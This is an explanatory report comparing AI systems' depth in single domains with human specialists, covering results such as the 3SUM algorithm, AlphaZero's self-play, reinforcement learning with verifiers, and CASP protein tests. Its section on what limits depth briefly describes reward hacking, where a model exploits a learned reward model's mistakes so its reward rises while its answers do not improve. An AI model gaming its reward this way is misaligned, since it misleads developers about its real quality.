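# Deep narrow expertise in AI systems compared with human specialists

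## What depth in one domain means

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do better than the best human specialists at particular tasks in fields such as board games, weather forecasting and mathematics. Some of these systems do only one thing. Others are the general models behind chatbots and coding agents, which can be extremely strong in one field and unremarkable in another. Comparing these systems with people raises problems of measurement. It also raises the question of what human experts have that other people lack, which psychologists have studied for decades.

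A result from October 2026 allows a concrete comparison between an AI system and human specialists. It concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of work had trimmed this only slightly, and many theorists came to assume that nobody could lower the exponent. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, produced an algorithm that lowers it from 2 to 1.9992. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. Two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), then simplified and strengthened it. They report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided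 Graphs* that they had earlier tried approaches of the same kind without success.

The result is deep because a whole community had failed to find it. Its practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, the new exponent cuts the number of steps by about one per cent, before overheads.

### Terms

A domain is a field of problems with its own knowledge and standards, such as Go, mammography or analytic number theory. A specialist is a person who has trained and practises in a domain. Depth in a domain is the difficulty of the problems that a person or system can reliably solve in it, and breadth is the number of domains they cover.

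The word "reliably" is an important part of that definition. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open mathematical problems and that the model solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of heavy computation per problem solved. Each solution is evidence of great depth on that problem. But a mathematician who brought the model one more open problem of the same kind should have expected it to fail.

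A narrow system is an AI system built for one domain, such as a weather model or a program that plays Go. A general-purpose model is trained on many domains. Claude is a general-purpose model, and in the 3SUM case only the task was narrow, so great depth does not require a narrow system.

Interpreting a model's test score requires an expert baseline, the score that specialists reach on the same test. Ethan Mollick's essay *Superhuman?* gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. People without special training score about 35% on it, and experts apparently score about 90% in their own fields. A model that scored 80% would do much better than untrained people but worse than the experts whose advice it might replace.

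A baseline doesn't help with questions that have no answer key. These require a verifier, which is any way to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one without relying on the judgement of whoever gave it. Game rules and physical measurements can both serve as verifiers. For 3SUM, the verifier was Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written so that a computer can check every step. An Anthropic model used Lean to certify the paper's main results.

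### Three senses of "deeper than any human"

People use the phrase for three different achievements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Depth in one domain most often means greater accuracy on the same questions, as when a machine reads the same scans as specialists and gets more of them right. The machine can do this without answering any question that every specialist gets wrong. Suppose ten radiologists each miss a different handful of tumours. A program that misses fewer than any one of them is more accurate than each of them, but it may not have found any tumour that all ten missed.

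An AI system can also settle questions that nobody had settled, as Claude did with 3SUM. Its performance on such a question can't be usefully compared with specialists' scores, because none of them had solved it, so the assessment depends entirely on the verifier that checks the answer.

Finally, a machine may hold knowledge that people lack, meaning that its success depends on an idea or method no person can explain. This can be temporary. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is intractable. The proof came with a Lean version, which gave people strong reason to believe it before anyone could follow it. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human. The complexity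 theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the central construction "alien craziness". About three weeks later, after studying it closely with colleagues and with an AI model's help, Moshkovitz was giving whiteboard talks on it.

The 3SUM algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and specialists could analyze it with tools they already had. An AI system can therefore settle an open question using ideas that are mostly familiar to people in the field.

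### Why "superhuman" needs stated conditions

In this report, a system is superhuman in a domain if it is better than the best human specialists at a stated task under stated conditions. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Superhuman?*, an essay Mollick wrote when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, applies it to systems that beat most people or most experts. The choice of comparison group can change the verdict. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but Mollick cites a reanalysis that put it at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th of those who passed, which is about the score of an average new lawyer.

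Cost also matters when comparing AI systems with people. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles, well above the average for paid online workers, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at about $3,000 a puzzle. A person could do one for about $5. Prices fall quickly, so cost comparisons should include the date.

Comparisons of time can mislead in a different way, because even accurate times don't show how much of a problem was solved, whether the solution was proved, or how much help the solver had. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks, which was to divide the arrows of a network into three round trips that each visit every point once. Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction in about an hour, but it covered only networks of odd size. When the model went on to the even sizes, it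 got stuck and eventually could no longer write working programs. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, who ran the session, had to restart it after errors and repeatedly remind the model to record its progress. Knuth then wrote the proof that the construction always works. Other people, using other models, settled the even case within about a week.

A specialist's performance can also depend on tools. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes a 1998 experiment, organised by the chess champion Garry Kasparov, in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 in ordinary play a month earlier, but this time he only drew 3–3. He explained that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If tools can narrow the gap between two human players this much, then a specialist working from memory is a different baseline from one with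 a computer and a library, and a study should specify which one the AI system beat.

### What limits a human specialist

A good part of expertise is a store of familiar patterns. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a middle-game position with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the differences between the players vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

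"Perception in Chess" proposes that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but that a master's items are larger. Where a beginner remembers one pawn, a master remembers a familiar group of four or five pieces. The study tested only three players, a very small sample, but its main result matched earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. De Groot had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but start from better ones.

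Building such a store is slow. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), cite an estimate that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and they estimate that learning these takes a decade of serious play. That is about 14 to 27 new patterns a day.

Practice improves judgement only if it gives people information they can learn from. Kahneman and Klein argue that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, connect the two conditions: people need immediate, accurate feedback, and experience can provide it only when the task is predictable. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used a similar idea to explain why decision researchers and cognitive scientists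 disagreed about how good experts are. They had studied experts whose performance differed because their tasks differed. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had mostly looked at fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable.

A chess player finds out within hours that a plan was bad, but someone who forecasts politics decades ahead may never find out that a forecast was wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) names long-range political prediction as a task where expertise tends to break down. Specialists in a domain with poor feedback may have long careers and little depth, so beating an expert baseline there is weak evidence that an AI system has deep expertise.

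Skill also carries over less than one might expect. Radiologists spend their working lives searching complicated images for small, half-hidden things. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) recorded the eye movements of radiologists and laypeople as they looked for hidden targets in picture puzzles, including a "Where's Waldo" scene. The radiologists were no better at detecting the targets, and on average they took longer both to search the pictures and to first land on a target. Other studies have found that radiologists are more sensitive to contrast, so some low-level ability may transfer even though the skill of searching does not.

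Kilov collects similar findings from elsewhere. Neurologists do poorly on cardiac cases. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator, but earlier practice on that simulator did. Experience can also make it harder to adapt. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adjusting, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate specific patterns and seem flexible only because they have met so many cases. Kilov is arguing against the view that real intelligence consists in covering many cases with a few general ideas, as physicists do with the inverse-square law. Kilov grants that this happens but thinks it is uncommon.

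The economist Benjamin Jones has described a limit on whole fields, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to learn much of what earlier generations found before they can add to it. As the stock of knowledge grows, they can train for longer or specialise more narrowly. Narrower specialists then need larger teams to cover what one person could once cover alone. In a 2009 study, Jones found that inventors had over time become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. These trends fit the theory but don't prove it, because other causes could contribute to them. Easier communication, for instance, also makes teamwork easier. If Jones is right, long training uses up years in which people might have done original work, and a useful link between two specialities may go unnoticed because nobody knows both.

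### Which of these limits bind a machine

Building expertise in an AI system mainly takes computing power and data rather than years of practice. Developers can run training on thousands of processors at once, and programs like those that mastered Go can generate their own practice by playing against themselves. Developers can also copy a trained model for almost nothing, whereas every new surgeon starts from the beginning.

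The human short-term memory limit of about five items does not apply to AI systems either. A chess program stores a random position as exactly as a real one. Language models do have limited working space, though, and they tend to lose track of earlier work in long tasks. Some of the lost results and repeated reminders in Knuth's account look like examples of this problem.

Machines need feedback to learn, just as people do. A machine may detect regularities too faint for a person to notice, which widens the range of learnable tasks somewhat, but more computation can't find a regularity that doesn't exist. Where a verifier exists, a machine can collect feedback far faster than any person. When outcomes arrive late or never, developers have to rely largely on human opinion about what a good answer looks like. Machines are therefore likely to pull furthest ahead in domains like games and mathematics,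 where results are easy to check.

A program that only plays Go is narrower than any human specialist, since even the most dedicated Go professional has other skills, such as driving a car. A general-purpose model covers many domains, but its strengths are uneven, so success at one task in a job is weak evidence that it can do related tasks.

The burden of knowledge seems to limit a general-purpose model much less than a human specialist, because the model can train on the literature of many fields at once and needs no team to combine them. The 3SUM result is not clear evidence of this advantage, although the session began in cryptography and ended with a 1982 paper on matrix multiplication. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew the relevant literature well and had tried the better-known Coppersmith–Winograd identities "and more", so they probably did not lack breadth. Claude's algorithm rests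 on an older identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, that happened to have the right structure. Persistence in trying variants, or luck, would explain the result at least as well as breadth.

The burden on people in a field may even grow. OpenAI published the Unique Games proof on the same day as more than 370 other results, and specialists who wanted to use them had to start learning them one at a time.

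## Theory: how a machine can surpass the experts it learned from

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, but AI systems can surpass the best human experts in several ways. Some systems hardly learn from people at all. Others combine what many people know, or work on one problem for far longer than a person would.

### Practice against a verifier

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no human games and no advice on strategy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

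The program has two parts. The first is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, plus an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The second is a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

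Grill and colleagues (2020) analyse this rule in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Q is the average result of the simulations through the move so far, and P is the probability the network gives the move. "Total visits" counts how often the search has chosen any move from this position, "visits" counts how often it has chosen this one, and the constant c sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely chosen.

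Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position with two moves. Move A has 90 visits, an average result of 0.50 and a network probability of 0.8, so it scores 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.59. Move B has 10 visits, an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/11, or about 0.63. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. If four more visits leave B's average unchanged, its bonus shrinks enough for A to score higher.

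When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the program uses that estimate to update Q for every move on the path. After the simulations, the program chooses a move based on how many visits each move received.

The network then learns from two things. Its move probabilities shift towards the search's visit counts, and its estimate of the result shifts towards what actually happened in the game, which the rules determine. Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

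(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, while π is the search's distribution over moves and p is the network's. The last term, with its own constant c, keeps the network's parameters θ small. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network a better target.

This only works if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. Grill and colleagues show that the visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing moves with high average results and staying close to the network's probabilities. As the number of simulations grows, the network's probabilities have less influence and the search's results have more. With very few simulations the method works much less well, partly because the search may never visit a good move.

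No part of this loop refers to a human player, so human skill doesn't limit how strong the program can become. AlphaZero started from random moves and, after four hours of training, overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program already far stronger than any person. The training used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. During training, AlphaZero independently discovered and often played the 12 most popular human openings, so any strong learner could evidently discover some of what people had learned about chess.

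### The same idea in language models

For a language model, questions with checkable answers can take the place of a game's rules. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that learned this way. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared the final answers with the correct one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and rewarded the attempts that passed. A second, equally weighted reward went to attempts that set out their reasoning and answer in the required format.

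Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and only correctness counts, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had taught it to.

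The parallel with AlphaZero is only partial. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It also had no opponent that improved along with it, so this kind of training needs someone to keep finding harder questions.

Researchers also disagree about what this kind of training adds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks the training only makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally, and another that thinks it creates new abilities. A common test is to count the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five small models with 256 attempts per problem. The share of problems solved at least once fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points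 after ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours the first camp.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sides with the second camp, arguing that a model can build new solutions out of steps it has learned to do more reliably. The two views are closer than they sound. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the proof in about 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but in practice it can now prove something it previously couldn't. Since depth is about what a system can solve reliably, improving an existing skill adds depth even if the first camp is right.

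### Pooling many experts

A model can also beat its sources without a verifier, by cancelling out their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model doing better than the best of the experts who produced its training data. The paper proves that exact imitation can't achieve this in a simple setting where all the experts face the same questions. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do as a group, so its average score equals the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

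Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than its most probable answer, can let it surpass the experts it learned from. Suppose half the players in some chess position find the right move and the rest are split among six different blunders. A model that imitates them exactly blunders half the time. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted, and in this position that move is the right one.

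A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If 11 judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single judge.

Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the judges share one misconception that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge still scores 70% overall, but the majority scores just under 80%, and adding more judges barely helps. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI models that share errors. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each judge is independently right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

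Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on written records of online games, without giving them the rules or a board. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At very low temperature, the 1000 and 1300 models played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model didn't surpass the players it learned from. Its training games were less varied, probably because better players' errors overlap more, so a vote would cancel out fewer of them.

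Most of the gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious mistake. This matches the theory but also shows how limited this kind of improvement is. A rating of 1500 is far below master level, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Joining fields that no one person masters

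Voting fails when most people share a misconception, as non-specialists often do. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject are also the ones who write about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. By the same logic, it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Imitation reproduces people's errors on subjects like conspiracy theories, where those most eager to write are the worst informed.

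Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with artificial experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, a model trained on their texts got nearly every fact right. The model's knowledge was broader than any single expert's, but not deeper, since some expert already knew each answer.

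Showing that a model has greater depth than the experts it learned from requires questions that none of them could answer. Abreu and colleagues created such questions by chaining two facts. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another might know where that writer was born, but neither knows where the book's author was born. They trained a model on all the single facts, plus 80,000 chained facts, each within one expert's knowledge. On chains that combined facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it could write out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time.

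So a model can have learned both facts needed for an answer and still fail to combine them. Writing out the steps helps because it splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The experiment is much simpler than research, where nobody says in advance which two facts to combine. AI-written proofs that connect distant branches of mathematics are a much harder test of this ability.

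Ordinary language also provides some evidence. Cunningham cites a study in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only about 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It had presumably learned many of the facts from text in other languages, so it could probably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.

### Heavy computation on one problem

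People get tired and have other things to do, but a machine can keep working on a problem for as long as someone pays for the computing. For many problems, this alone makes a large difference.

The simplest method is to try many times. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. But finding a correct solution among the 256 is easy with a verifier and may be very hard without one. One substitute for a verifier is to take the most common answer. When DeepSeek-AI did this with 16 answers per question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

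A trained network can make search more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed it towards promising moves. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Learning where to look makes each further second of search more useful.

Neither repeated attempts nor voting helps if the model has no chance of solving the problem. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean, addresses this by continuing to learn while it works. When a problem is very hard, it generates millions of variants and trains on them, with Lean checking the proofs. This can raise its chance of solving the original. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from a 2024 mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a silver medal.

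### Patterns that people do not perceive

A machine may also find patterns in data that people have missed. Cunningham imagines a model trained on old astronomical records that contain a cycle nobody has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer of the time would have, because that is how people answered such questions. If the user instead has it continue a log of observations, it may give the position the cycle implies. A model could therefore contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers to direct questions.

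In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model surpassing the experts it learned from. But research going back to the 1950s found that much simpler machines, basic statistical formulas, beat clinical experts at judgements based on a few cues.

People also know things they can't put into words, and a model may be able to use this knowledge in ways they can't. Most of us can recognise a good summary more easily than we can write one. In one study that Cunningham describes, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may overstate the model's skill, because it isn't clear that the human writers were trying to produce what the raters wanted.

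If researchers train a model to read scans using radiologists' opinions, then score it against those same opinions, the score can't show that the model detects more than radiologists do. Biopsy results would allow a fair test, because they don't depend on what anyone saw in the scan.

Cunningham also separates two standards: making smaller errors on average than the best individual human, and beating a panel in which the best-placed human answers each question. An imitator can meet the first by pooling people's opinions and collecting their specialities. To meet the second, it has to combine knowledge across people, find patterns they missed or draw on knowledge they can't express.

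### Do specialised systems win?

These mechanisms don't settle whether the system with the deepest expertise in a domain will be one built only for that domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that it will. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the No Free Lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats the others when you average over all possible problems. A method does well on some problems only because its assumptions suit them, and it does worse on others as a result. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes a system worse at another. Their main example of successful focus is AlphaFold,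 which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that AI has repeatedly advanced by replacing specialist knowledge with general methods and more computing power, but they distinguish using knowledge about a domain from concentrating on it. They argue that a protein-folding system will do better if it works only on proteins, even if future developers need to know very little about proteins to build it.

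The theorem gives the argument little support because it averages over every possible problem, including countless problems with no pattern, while real domains have a lot in common. A medical question can involve chemistry, statistics and careful reading, so training on other subjects may help a model answer it. The theorem doesn't establish whether this benefit outweighs the harm from negative transfer.

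The point about resources is stronger, but it assumes equal budgets. A general-purpose model has far more customers to pay for its training than a narrow medical system does, so even the medical part of its work may get more computing power.

Goldfeder and colleagues also note that many general-purpose models send each query to specialised parts of the network, and count this as specialisation inside the model. This weakens their claim as a prediction, because the success of a chatbot with specialised parts can't count against it.

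*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HealthBench, which scores replies in health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. The general-purpose models consistently did better, and GPT-5 did best. In a revised version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, general-purpose models also beat the clinical tools when reviewers didn't know which system had produced which answer.

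The study was controversial. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions but allowed that the basic observation might be right. One difficulty is that models may have seen published exam questions during training. Another is that OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, also created HealthBench. And as Spichak (2026) points out in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the more important question is how these systems affect real patients, which test scores don't measure.

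The result is still good evidence against assuming that a product made for doctors gives better answers than a general chatbot. It is weaker evidence against Goldfeder and colleagues' claim, because it compares finished products that differ in many ways, including the age and size of the underlying models and the sources they consult. A proper test of the claim would give two teams the same computing budget and have one train a model only for medicine.

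Specialisation probably helps most where a domain has its own kind of data, such as protein structures or board positions, and gains little from other kinds. For reading and reasoning about text, breadth is likely to help more, and a narrow product has to keep up with general-purpose models that improve every few months.

### What caps depth

DeepSeek-AI expects machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, however hard the task is for humans. Many tasks do not meet that condition. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability", in which the methods that work so well in mathematics and programming have no reliable reward to learn from when the right answer is ambiguous.

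The usual substitute is a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The first model can learn to exploit the second one's mistakes, so that its reward rises while its answers get no better, a problem known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained its final R1 model, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Such a substitute can support some improvement, but it becomes less reliable the more a developer trains a model on it.

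Slow feedback is a different limit, because a verifier exists but takes too long. As of early 2025, DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and its R1 model was not much better at software engineering than the company's previous model. Engineers can often speed up software tests or run many at once. They have fewer ways to get faster feedback on a medical treatment when the outcome is whether the patient is alive in ten years.

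Feedback can also be too sparse. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Cai and colleagues point out that this happens on exactly the problems beyond a model's current ability. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards are especially scarce when a model has never been exposed to a domain or style of reasoning.

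Cai and colleagues found a partial remedy. In each of three rounds, they showed the models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Before this, the five models had between them failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. Afterwards they could solve 226 of those, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. The remedy needs a teacher who can already solve such problems, and there may not be one at the frontier of a field. Without such a teacher, one option is to generate easier variants of the problems, as AlphaProof does.

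The last limit is chance in the outcomes themselves. Suppose 70% of patients with identical medical records recover. Nobody working from those records can predict recovery correctly more than 70% of the time. Chance also limits forecasts given as probabilities. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), and skill can reduce only the first term. For these patients, a perfect forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, while a doctor who says 60% has an error of 0.22. In a domain like this, a machine could make the best possible forecasts from the records and still score only slightly better than a competent specialist.

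Some of what looks like chance is really missing information. A new blood test might separate patients who are very likely to recover from those who are unlikely to, and both the doctor and the machine could then make better predictions. Applying more computing power to the old records would not have the same effect.

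## Contests and forecasts decided by the outcome

Games and forecasts provide the cleanest comparisons between AI systems and specialists. The rules of chess determine who won, and a hurricane's position on Friday shows whose forecast on Monday was closer. A judge can score both sides without understanding how either reached its answer.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses the history of chess to show why outcomes can be a better measure than expert judgment. In 1970, researchers could have measured a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves, and the grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades. This would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters played were not always the ones that won. Graders tend to mark down moves that are better than the ones they would have chosen. When programs play each other, the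 results can rank them however far they are beyond human strength.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game AlphaGo made a move, known as Move 37, that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A panel of experts scoring the game move by move would probably have deducted points for Move 37.

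### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The rules made each game's result indisputable, but six games are weak evidence of which side was stronger. If two equal players each win a quarter of their games against each other and draw the rest, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Manheim notes that chess programs took about another decade to become far better than the best grandmasters.

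AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, but in a five-game match a player of exactly Lee's strength would win at least four games about 19% of the time. Later results are much harder to attribute to luck. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites the record of ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. An equal player would do that about once in a million tries. KataGo, a newer program that anyone can download, beat ELF OpenGo early in its development and has become much stronger since.

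Chess players and programmers turn results like these into ratings, using versions of a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points lower than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/57, or about 0.02. Over 100 games, the weaker player should collect just under two points, perhaps from three or four draws and no wins.

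Today's best chess engines are rated roughly 700 points above the best human players. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014, while the top engines have ratings above 3600 on computer lists. The comparison is approximate because grandmasters no longer play serious matches against engines, and the human and computer rating lists have almost no games in common.

The formula can also convert a match score into a rating lead, which helps show how much match conditions matter. In the 100-game match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Critics objected that Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on every move and had very little memory for storing positions it had analysed. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match on more normal terms, with three hours a side plus 15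 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points, about half the earlier figure. Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network to it.

Elo's formula assumes that strength is a single number. A gap of 350 points means that the stronger player outscores the weaker by about 7.5 to 1. If A is 350 points above B, and B is 350 points above C, then A should outscore C by 7.5 × 7.5, or about 56 to 1, even if A and C never meet. This works quite well for ordinary players. It fails for players that beat champions but lose to amateurs, and researchers have built programs with this pattern of results.

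### Protein structures in blind tests

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Research groups receive only the sequences and submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements.

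The main score for a single protein runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If those four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. The organisers treat a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, which also has errors.

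In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. The other entrants were specialists using software their laboratories had developed over many years, so the result compares AlphaFold 2 with the best methods specialists had, a stronger baseline than unaided judgement. AlphaFold 2 also had some specialist help, since DeepMind's team adjusted its procedure by hand for a few difficult targets.

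DeepMind published AlphaFold's code in 2021, and by the contest's next round most of the leading groups were building on it. So the contest now mostly compares specialists who use AlphaFold with AlphaFold running on its own, and the specialists have often done better. They generate many more candidate structures, give the program better information about related proteins, and choose among the candidates more carefully.

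This still made a large difference on some problems in the 2024 round. Predicting the shape of a single protein had become close to routine, but predicting how an antibody attaches to its target was much harder. The best group succeeded on over 60% of these cases with a method that did not rely mainly on AlphaFold. On RNA, a different kind of biological molecule, human experts ran all of the top groups, which outperformed the fully automatic entries. Even these groups did poorly, and no prediction for a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

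Each round of CASP covers only around a hundred targets. According to Hassabis, DeepMind has predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and nearly all of these have no measured structure to compare with the prediction. The blind tests are good evidence about proteins that resemble the targets but weaker evidence about unusual ones.

### Hurricane forecasts

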